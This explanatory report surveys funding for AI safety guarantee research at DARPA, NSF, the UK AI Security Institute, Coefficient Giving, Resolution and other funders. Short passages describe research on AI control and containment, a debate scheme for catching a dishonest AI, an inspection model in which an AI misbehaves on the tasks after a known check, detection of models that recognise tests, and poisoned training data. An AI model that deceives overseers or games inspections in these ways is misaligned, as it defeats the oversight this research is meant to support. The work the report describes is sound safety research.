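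The programme has two 18-month phases, and DARPA told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025. Neither the call nor the programme's page gives a total budget. One known award is a $3.7 million contract for the software company Kitware to lead testing, announced in its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware is building a toolkit that checks the theory teams' predictions against large datasets and full-scale models. It says AIQ has many teams, so its contract is probably a small part of the programme's cost.

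DARPA's reviewers assess each proposal without comparing it with the others, whereas ARIA weighs proposals as a portfolio. They look first at scientific merit, then at the contribution to DARPA's mission, and last at whether the costs are realistic. DARPA also warns applicants not to propose low-risk ideas and junior staff to make their bids look cheap. This approach suits speculative mathematics that has some military use.

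### CLARA

DARPA's next programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), opened on 10 February 2026. It offers up to $2 million per award over 24 months. Neither DARPA's official page, *CLARA* (2026), nor the briefing for applicants gives the programme's total funding.

CLARA combines two branches of AI, machine learning and automated reasoning. Machine learning handles messy data well but gives weak assurance that its answers are right. Automated reasoning proves each conclusion from explicit rules, but it works only where someone can supply suitable rules. DARPA says companies usually attach a reasoning tool to a finished language model, which limits what the tool can assure. The agency wants researchers to build the learning and reasoning parts together.

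*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering* (Grosof, 2026) gives military examples, including a target-selection system that might use a neural network to recognise objects and logical rules to apply the rules of engagement, such as one against striking too close to a school bus. An officer could then see which rules led to a decision and correct any faulty ones. Grosof, who manages the programme, also expects uses in supply chains, medicine and finance.

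Teams in CLARA's first technical area develop the combined methods, and teams in the second build a shared software library from them. In the first phase, which lasts 15 months, each method must join at least one kind of machine learning to one kind of automated reasoning. In the second phase, which lasts nine months, each method must include at least two kinds of machine learning. In both phases, the results must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems.

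The reasoning must also run in a practical amount of time. Grosof gives the example of 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. There are 2^600 possible combinations, more than 10^180, and a general description of the probabilities needs a number for each. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. If the groups are not really independent, the system may calculate a probability correctly from a false assumption, which is another example of the gap between the world model and reality.

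DARPA sets a limit on errors even for systems whose results are fully verifiable, because a proof can show only that a decision follows from the rules and the neural network's output. If the network misclassifies a school bus as a lorry, the proof may be valid and the decision still wrong. If the network misses 1% of school buses, a rule protecting school buses will fail for about 1% of them. CLARA could therefore produce strong guarantees about the reasoning in an AI system, but a bound for the whole system would still need good evidence about how often the learned parts make mistakes.

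### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF came closer to explicitly asking for quantitative safety guarantees in its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call (2023) than DARPA did in any of its programmes. NSF ran the programme with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Good Ventures foundation. The call covered any system with components that learn from data, from power networks to chatbots.

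Applicants had to say in plain English what safety meant for their system and why it mattered, and to identify the conditions under which the system would be safe. They also had to provide a method for establishing how safe the system was, and check the method with rigorous simulations, prototypes and real systems, which could be small-scale. These requirements correspond closely to the safety specification, the world model and the evidence for ε. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the sections covering these requirements.

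NSF accepted either proof or analysis backed by experiments, because it thought that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible. Test data for the experiments was to be generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic conditions. NSF excluded projects that made systems safer only by making them more accurate, and research on defending systems against attackers.

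NSF planned to spend $10 million on about nine projects in each of the 2023 and 2024 financial years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, or about $1 million each.

Judging by NSF's short descriptions, about six of the 11 projects aimed mainly at guarantees or verification. A team at the University of Pennsylvania proposed a method of learning by trial and error with precise mathematical and empirical guarantees. Harvard researchers planned to develop theoretical assurances that generative AI would not stray from its intended behaviour. A project at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of South Carolina was about "guaranteed tubes", a control engineering term for regions around a planned path that a vehicle is guaranteed to stay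 inside. Other projects were further from guarantees. One at the University of Virginia, for example, would search for rare traffic situations that make self-driving software fail and then improve the software. That is useful safety work, but finding and fixing failures does not by itself establish an upper limit on how many remain.

The second round had a deadline of 16 January 2024 and a planned budget of another $10 million, subject to available funds. The $20 million total is therefore a planned figure, while NSF announced $10.9 million for the first round. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If NSF included that grant in the $20 million, it would be a quarter of the planned total, and adding public and philanthropic spending together could count it twice.

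NSF has since archived the call. The closest thing to a replacement is AI Forge, which NSF developed with DARPA. However, AI Forge has a different purpose, and NSF does not describe it as a successor.

### AI Forge

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI. AI Forge funds university research on interpretability (making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people), control (getting AI systems to carry out people's intentions reliably and correcting them when they do not), and adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems working properly under deliberate attack).

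DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's guide for applicants, argues that military AI raises problems that companies neglect because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. DARPA says this leaves the problems "underfunded and under-explored", but gives no figures. The argument is more convincing for AI that meets military certification standards, which few civilian customers need, than for AI agents that attackers cannot manipulate. Many civilian customers need such agents, so companies that sell agents already have good reason to work on the problem. DARPA hopes that companies will invest once universities have shown that an approach works, so it is offering to pay for the riskiest stage rather than support a field indefinitely.

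DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards each year. In the first cycle, however, each project could cost at most $1.5 million including overheads, with computing budgeted separately, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Granted AI, a listing service, gives 24 August 2026 as the application deadline. A council chooses which teams may present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. The non-profit Riverside Research handles the contracts. New calls should follow about every six months. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

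The table compares AI Forge with the programme that NSF archived.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Longest project | 3 or 4 years | 1 year |
| Largest project budget | $800,000 or $1.5m | $1.5m in the first cycle, plus computing |
| What applicants must offer | evidence that a system meets a stated safety property | progress on one of 15 challenges |
| Defence against attackers | excluded | one of three research areas |
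| Published total | $20m planned over two years | $40m, period not stated |

The $40 million figure for AI Forge comes from a Defense Department announcement about cooperation with NSF, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, did not say who would pay or whether the figure covered the whole programme. If all of it went to projects of $1.5 million, it would pay for 26 of them, not counting computing and administration costs.

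Only some of that funding is likely to go to guarantees. DARPA uses the word "verifiable" throughout its 15 challenges, but usually means that someone can check a record or repeat a test. Three challenges explicitly call for proofs or bounds. One, in the control area, includes provably secure containment for AI agents. The other two, on robustness, call for protocols that let AI agents cooperate securely even when an attacker has taken over some of them, and for ways to limit how far tampered training data can affect a model.

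The challenge on training data illustrates one kind of guarantee about a learned system. One approach is to split the data into 1,000 parts, train a small model on each and use the answer most of the models give. If 700 models give one answer and 300 give another, an attacker would have to tamper with at least 200 parts to remove the majority. Altering up to 199 examples therefore cannot change the answer, whatever the altered examples contain. This method is a poor fit for the largest models, which gain much of their ability from learning from all the data together.

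The proposals for secure containment and cooperation would mainly yield artefact guarantees, because the proofs would be about the software around the AI. A fourth challenge is to better estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. Such estimates could support a statistical bound, but DARPA wants them as part of a broader body of test evidence. The remaining 11 challenges are mostly about explaining, monitoring, testing and correcting AI systems. Researchers could apply formal methods to some of these, but they would compete with teams whose approaches fit the brief better.

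AI Forge allows each university only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge, so a group that works on guarantees may have to persuade its university to choose it over colleagues in interpretability or security. The one-year grants are also short for this kind of research. HACMS ran for four and a half years, and NSF's earlier grants lasted up to four. AI systems that write proofs may shorten the work, but a new mathematical theory of how models behave could easily take longer than a year, and short grants make it harder to build an academic career on such work. AI Forge is best suited to teams that already have a promising method and want to try it on a frontier model.

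## The UK AI Security Institute's pooled grants and other public funds

Alignment theory is a small part of the American programmes but a much larger part of the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the UK AI Security Institute runs with money from governments, foundations and AI companies. The institute is a government research body that studies serious risks from advanced AI. The fund grew from £15 million in July 2025 to £27 million in February 2026, enough for 60 projects. The institute promised a second round for summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

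### Who pays and who chooses

The partners put money into a common fund, and the institute chooses the projects. A company or foundation can therefore support research in complexity theory or economics without hiring people who can judge it, and researchers need to apply only once. The first partners included ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the foundation Schmidt Sciences, the AI company Anthropic, and Amazon Web Services. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that is also a partner, Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits on top of the original £15 million.

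The Alignment Project opened with about $20 million, which was large for its field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The Alignment Project's grants can last more than a year, so its money may be spread over a longer period.

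OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three other partners joined the fund in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in additional money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, nearly half the increase and about a fifth of the enlarged fund.

OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. This is plausible for the first round, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant. Later rounds would be harder to insulate from the company's influence, because it can decide whether to contribute again, and without its money the institute's fund would be a fifth smaller.

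The published figures do not show how much each of the other partners gave. Adding ARIA's own spending to the Alignment Project's £27 million could therefore count ARIA's contribution twice.

### Why the institute wants proofs

The institute orders its research priorities roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. According to *AISI Alignment Project*, My Research Connect's listing for applicants, the order begins with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Cognitive science, interpretability and various kinds of experimental work come later.

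The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* argues that high assurance about alignment will require formal guarantees as well as observation. The institute is particularly interested in methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

Suppose the systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, and the judge has time to check only one step. The judge asks both for the intermediate result at the halfway point. If they agree, the dispute must lie in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first. Each question halves the disputed stretch, so 20 questions narrow it to a single step, which the judge can check. An honest system will therefore beat a dishonest one, no matter how much more capable they both are than the judge.

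The argument assumes that the problem breaks down into steps a person can check, and that at least one system answers honestly. Theorists can try to prove when honesty is the winning strategy, but they also have to ask whether training would produce systems that follow it.

The UK AI Security Institute has published statements from two of the project's advisers on why proofs matter. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, thinks provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the scoring, so a safeguard that works in most cases may fail in the very cases that training finds. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the University of California, Berkeley, says that attackers will target AI systems, a reason closer to DARPA's.

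### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers could apply from 30 July to 10 September 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101.

The institute planned to send applicants its first decisions on 17 September, a week after the deadline. If it kept to that plan, its staff reviewed more than 100 applications a day. Such quick screening may disadvantage theorists, because the practical value of a theorem often takes longer to explain than that of an experiment.

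Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to work with a research sponsor from the institute on the budget, the research plan and the explanation of how the work would make AI safer. This support is useful for a mathematician or economist who has never worked on AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

The institute funded 60 projects. About one applicant in eight reached the shortlist, and about three in five of those won a grant, an overall success rate of about 7.5%. That rate doesn't measure how many of the others deserved money, since the institute had deliberately invited people from fields where no one had considered the subject. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

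Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000, similar to the smaller grants in the National Science Foundation's archived programme.

### What the grants pay for

The institute's announcement does not divide the money between theory and experiments. A project's academic field is a poor guide, because a statistician may prove theorems or analyse test results. A better rule is to classify each project by the main result it is meant to produce:

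- a proof about an AI system's behaviour, or a bound on how often it fails
- a mathematical theory of alignment
- a measurement, a dataset, or a working system or training method

The table applies this rule to 11 projects. The institute described three of them, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, described four in Canada. The other descriptions come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

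| Project leaders | Subject | Main intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Jin | Groups of AI agents that work together | Proof or bound |
| Jiang | Very rare failures of language models | Proof or bound |
| Bergemann and Morris | Rules and incentives for AI systems | Theory |
| Smolin and Dworczak | Trust between people and AI | Theory |
| Van Roy | How training produces misaligned AI | Theory |
| Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Data needed to learn people's preferences | Theory |
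| Kong | Corrective training after release | Theory |
| LawZero | An AI system with little agency | System |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | More predictable training | Training method |
| Kahn | Physics data for testing theories of learning | Dataset |
| Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Whether models can tell they are being tested | Measurement |

Two of the 11 projects aim for a proof or bound, five for a theory, and four for empirical results. The proportions may differ across all 60, because these 11 are the ones that the funders or the researchers' employers chose to publicise. Some classifications are also close calls. For example, Kong proposes a statistical framework for deciding whether corrective training can be trusted as a safety measure, and this work will probably require both theorems and experiments.

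Bei Jiang's project at the University of Alberta comes closest to a quantitative safety guarantee in the strict sense. Jiang wants to measure failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never reveal a failure. Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where Jiang is a fellow, says the methods will come from other fields that deal with rare events.

One standard method of this kind is splitting. Suppose a conversation becomes harmful only by passing through three stages, the last being the harmful outcome, and the model reaches each stage from the one before it once in a hundred times. The overall failure rate is then one in a million. Testers can save the conversations that reach the first stage, restart the model from those points many times, and do the same at the second stage. With 10,000 runs for each stage, about 100 would reach it, enough to estimate the overall rate to within roughly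 17%. Ordinary testing would need about 33 million runs for the same precision, compared with 30,000 here. In practice the saving would be smaller, because many of the restarted runs would share the same few beginnings. Splitting also misses any failure that takes a different route.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people or machines do best by behaving as the designer wants. A toy example shows how such a rule could produce a guarantee. An AI system gains g if it misbehaves unnoticed and loses L if an inspector catches it. With a probability q of inspection, misbehaviour does not pay if

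q > g / (g + L)

If the loss is ten times the gain, inspecting slightly more than 9% of tasks is enough. The project also covers what AI systems should remember. Suppose the inspector checks one task in ten, chosen at random. A system that remembers the inspection can misbehave on all the tasks that follow it without being caught. If the designers erase its memory after each task, the system faces a 10% chance of inspection on every task, so the expected loss from misbehaving always exceeds the expected gain.

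The weak point is the assumption that someone knows g and L. Companies can estimate what an employee would gain from fraud, but nobody can yet read an AI system's goals reliably. Bergemann and Morris have since taken up this problem with Andrew Koh in a working paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows* describes it as an attempt to formalise how to govern an agent whose abilities and objectives people cannot fully observe. The working paper's title is close to that of the funded project, so it is probably one of the project's first results.

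Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford is working on a general mathematical model of how training could produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk. If the model yields a proof that certain conditions lead to misalignment, developers would know to avoid them, but misalignment might still arise in some other way. A proof that misalignment requires those conditions would be much more useful for guarantees, because developers could then rule out misalignment by showing that one of the conditions was absent.

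LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The components communicate in ordinary language, so the checker cannot offer the certainty of a proof checker. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. If it does, researchers could calculate the chance that training will end in one kind of model rather than another. A safety guarantee would also require them to work out which kinds are safe.

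### The missing second round

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the government both said a second round would open that summer. The institute also told researchers in *Our priority research areas* to expect applications to reopen in summer 2026. By August, however, it had posted a notice in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

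The notice gives no reason, but the first round may have used up the fund. In February the institute said £27 million was available, and it later said it had awarded more than £27 million in the first round alone. If so, a second round would have needed new contributions from the partners.

The institute also lost two of the people who ran the project. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who led the project's strategy and operations according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, left to help found the non-profit Resolution. Their departure may have made another round harder to organise, but Irving's *Reflections on AISI* gives family reasons for his leaving and does not mention the fund.

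Researchers who had planned to apply in a summer call lost their chance, including the 41 whose proposals were shortlisted but not funded. They had already spent a month improving their proposals with the institute's help, and some may have needed only a little more work. The gap also affects researchers who won grants. The Canadian grants last one year, with a possible second, so researchers who do not get an extension will need other money from early 2027. The team in Tübingen has two years of funding for five full-time researchers.

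The institute's other schemes are not a close substitute for the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund with a limit of £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. The fund covers wider problems in AI safety and security, such as cyber-attacks and misuse. It normally pays monthly in arrears, and only after researchers report on their milestones. A small non-profit may struggle to cover its costs while it waits. Milestones are also hard to set in mathematics, because researchers can rarely predict when they will prove a theorem.

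### Public money from Canada and Australia

Canada is contributing C$1 million (a little over £500,000) to the Alignment Project through CIFAR. The money supports the four Canadian projects in the table, each of which receives C$165,000 for the first year, plus computing resources. Those grants total C$660,000. If the remaining C$340,000 went to extensions at the same rate, it would fund a second year for two of the projects.

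Only two of the four projects are clearly about guarantees. One is Jiang's work on rare failures. In the other, Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to seek provable guarantees for AI agents that work together without supervision, since agents that are each safe alone may not be safe as a group. At the first-year rate, the two projects account for C$330,000, about the cost of one small academic team.

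According to Brooks, the four grants bring CIFAR's AI safety programme to 16 projects. The programme also covers subjects far from guarantees, such as synthetic evidence in the legal system, so its total budget would be a misleading measure of Canadian spending on guarantee research.

Australia contributes through the AI Safety Institute in its Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The British announcements of February 2026 list it as a new partner but do not include the amount it gave. The fund also supports researchers in countries whose governments are not partners, including the Tübingen team in Germany and Alex Smolin at Toulouse in France.

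## Charitable foundations and individual donors

In July 2026, Resolution, the non-profit that Geoffrey Irving left the UK AI Security Institute to help found, announced a grant of $160 million (about £120 million) from Coefficient Giving. That is more than the published budgets of the Safeguarded AI programme and the Alignment Project combined. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Two years before the grant, it had spent little on research of this kind.

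### How Coefficient Giving makes a grant

DARPA and the UK AI Security Institute publish calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving sometimes does too, but its staff find most recipients themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five usual stages. An investigator first talks to a possible recipient and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If the colleagues are interested, the investigator usually spends one to three months finding out what the recipient wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and what grants of different sizes would pay for. This takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. Complicated grants usually take four to six months.

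The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer note, and senior staff usually decide within a week or two. If they approve it, Coefficient Giving recommends the grant to a partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and pays. More than 99.5% of the grants that senior staff approved have been funded. Afterward, the investigator checks on progress, commonly every six months, and considers whether to renew the grant.

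Most recipients do not have to write formal reports or meet milestones before they are paid, which suits mathematicians. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American non-profits, but 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

This method works best for people the staff already know or can easily find. A specialist in verifying control software, for example, may have no contact with AI safety grantmakers and never come to their attention.

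Coefficient Giving has since made the process faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work says it is hurrying because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and a wave of new donors may be on the way. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years.

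### From $168 million to more than $1 billion

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and helping new organisations start) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Most of this money is for other kinds of safety work. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years. Resolution and a new institute for mathematicians, both described below, account for up to $170 million, or about a sixth of $1 billion.

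Other tallies of Coefficient Giving's spending differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. Public grants from its two main funds for AI and other global risks total about $400 million for 2025. That total is probably so high because the funds also pay for work on AI policy. Transformer published an estimate of $12 million a year in 2025, but it covered only technical alignment and oversight projects.

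A commitment may also take years to pay out, and Resolution will get part of its grant only if it meets certain conditions. A count of grants in the public database will miss those not yet listed, and the database has never been quite complete. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* offers basic information about "almost all" grants.

### Guarantees before the rise

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2024, is the best-known breakdown of the earlier spending. It sorts the grants in Open Philanthropy's database by subject and counts $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year. Of that, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. The other $9 million or so covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training and everything else, so guarantee research can have received only a fraction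 of it.

The author also found that technical grants, excluding those for evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

These figures are rough. The author spent a few hours on them, classified most grants by their names alone, and warned of errors. The $28 million is only a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports for 2024. Two missing months cannot explain the gap, but the higher figure includes security work, and the database may have been well behind.

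The finding about evaluations is more reliable, because Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents. That is only 15% of the $168 million budget, so the 68% share applies only to the technical grants listed by October. Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals, so they may have reflected one year's priority more than a settled view. Open Philanthropy had earlier supported guarantee research through its $5 million grant to the National Science Foundation.

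The next large call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. Only two of them, grouped under "Trust from first principles", focused on theory. Open Philanthropy explained that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of tested theories about how they work, and that it wanted something similar for AI.

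One of the two areas is alignment theory, theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly. The other, which was among Open Philanthropy's eight favourites, is estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some internal quantity rises five standard deviations above its average. If the quantity follows a normal distribution, this will happen about once in 3.5 million inputs. Researchers could measure the average and the spread on a few thousand inputs and calculate the failure rate without seeing a failure. Ordinary testing would need about ten million trials without a failure to support the same figure. But extreme values may be much more common than a normal distribution predicts, and a few thousand ordinary inputs might not show it.

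Open Philanthropy's list did not include formal verification. Researchers with an entirely new plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could apply, but Open Philanthropy warned that it would set a high bar for such proposals. It also admitted that the list was not an objective ranking and favoured subjects its evaluators knew. Open Philanthropy may therefore have had nobody well placed to judge a strong proposal on guarantees.

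### What Resolution plans to do

Of Resolution's $160 million, $108 million is a base grant. The remaining $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution can pass a small part of the base grant on to researchers elsewhere. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and calls it the largest AI safety grant it has ever made.

The new organisation brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. It hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

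Resolution aims for "higher confidence" rather than a guarantee. The term means principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in training and tests will also do so on long tasks in the outside world. Resolution argues that people would ideally have a proof that a superintelligence was safe before they built it, but will probably have to settle for much less.

One source of confidence would be a better understanding of how neural networks learn. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. Its central formula is roughly

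F ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is a solution's average error, and λ measures its complexity. An idealised learner picks the solution with the lowest F. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.10 and λ = 50. The learner will pick the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and the complicated one after that. If the simple solution were to help the user and the complicated one were to do whatever scores well, developers would want to know when the switch would happen. Real training matches the idealised learner only loosely, so for now the theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what a model will do.

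Another source of confidence would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low if training goes on for long enough. In symbols, there is some number of steps N such that

P(unsafe behaviour after n steps) ≤ ε for every n ≥ N

This looks much like a quantitative safety guarantee, but the theorem may not give the size of N. The chance of unsafe behaviour could fall towards zero too slowly to be useful. If it falls as 1/n, it reaches one in a million after a million steps. If it falls as 1/ln n, reaching the same level takes a number of steps with more than 400,000 digits.

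Such theorems exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove one. It plans instead to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to change real training to fit those assumptions more closely. Someone would still have to judge whether the fit is close enough. If the plan works, it will give developers better reasons for confidence, but probably not a value of ε for a particular system.

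Each line of research is meant to help the others. For example, learning theory might show whether training can reach the honest strategy that debate between AI systems relies on. Resolution wants the specialists in one organisation because groups that compare notes every six months would have only a few chances to do so if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

### Why Resolution expects theory to suit automation

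AI agents can now produce far more ideas than people can check. Experiments filter out some of the bad ones, and Resolution argues mathematics provides a second filter. Suppose one idea in 20 is sound, and an experiment passes 90% of the sound ideas and 10% of the unsound ones. About a third of the ideas that pass will be sound. If an attempted proof then filters the remaining ideas equally well, the share rises to about 81%. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but an error in the original question could get past both.

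Clark (2026) describes an early project in *Import AI 478*. A Resolution researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for formalizing the resolution of singularities, a theorem that singular learning theory relies on, in the proof language Lean. Other agents carried out the plan in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. That is about an eighth of 1% of the base grant, so Resolution could afford many such projects.

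Mathematicians have known the theorem since the 1960s, so the project provides a foundation for later work rather than direct evidence about any AI's safety. But Clark reports that Resolution has already used the results to extend parts of the theory.

Choosing what to prove will be the harder test. Resolution acknowledges that current models have worse judgement about this than the best human researchers, and it is "not confident that automation will work in time". That uncertainty is a good reason for Coefficient Giving to fund a range of projects within Resolution, but it also means much of the $160 million may produce nothing developers can use.

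### Two new institutes for theorists

Coefficient Giving moved even faster for Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman was about to work on safety at OpenAI but instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley.

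The institute wants to develop methods for quantifying AI risks, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build the most advanced models. The first full semester starts in January 2027. Spending the whole $10 million on one group of 30 would come to about $330,000 per visitor, so the money could probably pay for more than one semester.

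Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes an institute run much like a university mathematics department, with seminars, guest lectures and working groups. Visitors will first learn the existing theory. The institute will publish some results as lecture notes or blog posts, without waiting for peer review. Skipping review saves time, but outsiders will need to check the work some other way, especially if a company wants to rely on it.

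By November 2026 the institute was hiring dozens of theorists and still looking for other donors, Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, an interview in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Tsimerman also plans to work with OpenAI and other companies. The institute has not yet had a semester to show results, so for now the grant is mainly a bet on the people. It may be worthwhile even if they prove nothing at first, since some of the visitors could take the subject back to their universities.

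The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similar aims. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. RESI wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and use mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before release.

The founders took their model from modern cryptography, which made progress by defining security precisely. In one standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and has to guess which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess noticeably better than chance. Nobody has an equally good definition of a safe AI, and finding one may be harder because developers may not know what harm to expect, whereas cryptographers can list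 an attacker's goals.

RESI also wants to know when guarantees still hold after many parts are combined. If each of 1,000 components has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most one in a thousand. But this assumes that each guarantee holds under the conditions the other components create. An AI agent tested with honest partners may behave quite differently with a partner that tries to deceive it.

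The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) page on the donation site Every.org lists two individual donors, Nick Fitz and Adrien Ecoffet, but no amounts.

### Other donors

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, started a $10 million AI safety programme in early 2025. Observer reported that the foundation had chosen more than two dozen researchers for grants of up to $500,000. The project closest to guarantee research was Yoshua Bengio's, on technology to reduce the risks of AI systems. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University received a grant to study why an attack designed for one model often works on others, research that is useful for security but does not put a limit on harm.

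Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that safety science is a public good, benefiting many people who do not pay for it. The foundation therefore concentrates on academics and non-profits. Grants of $500,000 can pay for a small university team, but not for the sort of computing that Resolution plans to use.

LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, wants its AI system to supervise others by estimating the probability that a proposed action is harmful and blocking the action if the probability is too high. If the limit is one in 100,000 and the estimates are accurate, the system would let through, on average, at most ten harmful actions for every million it allows. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which is hardest to check for the rare disasters that matter most.

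LawZero had raised $30 million by June 2025, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The money would therefore run out around the end of 2026. Early donors included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, which is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype.

Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists both him and the fund, along with ARIA, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Topos develops category theory, the mathematics that several of ARIA's teams use to combine world models. Tallinn and the fund have thus supported some of the same mathematics as the public agencies, though the list gives no amounts and Topos also works on other subjects.

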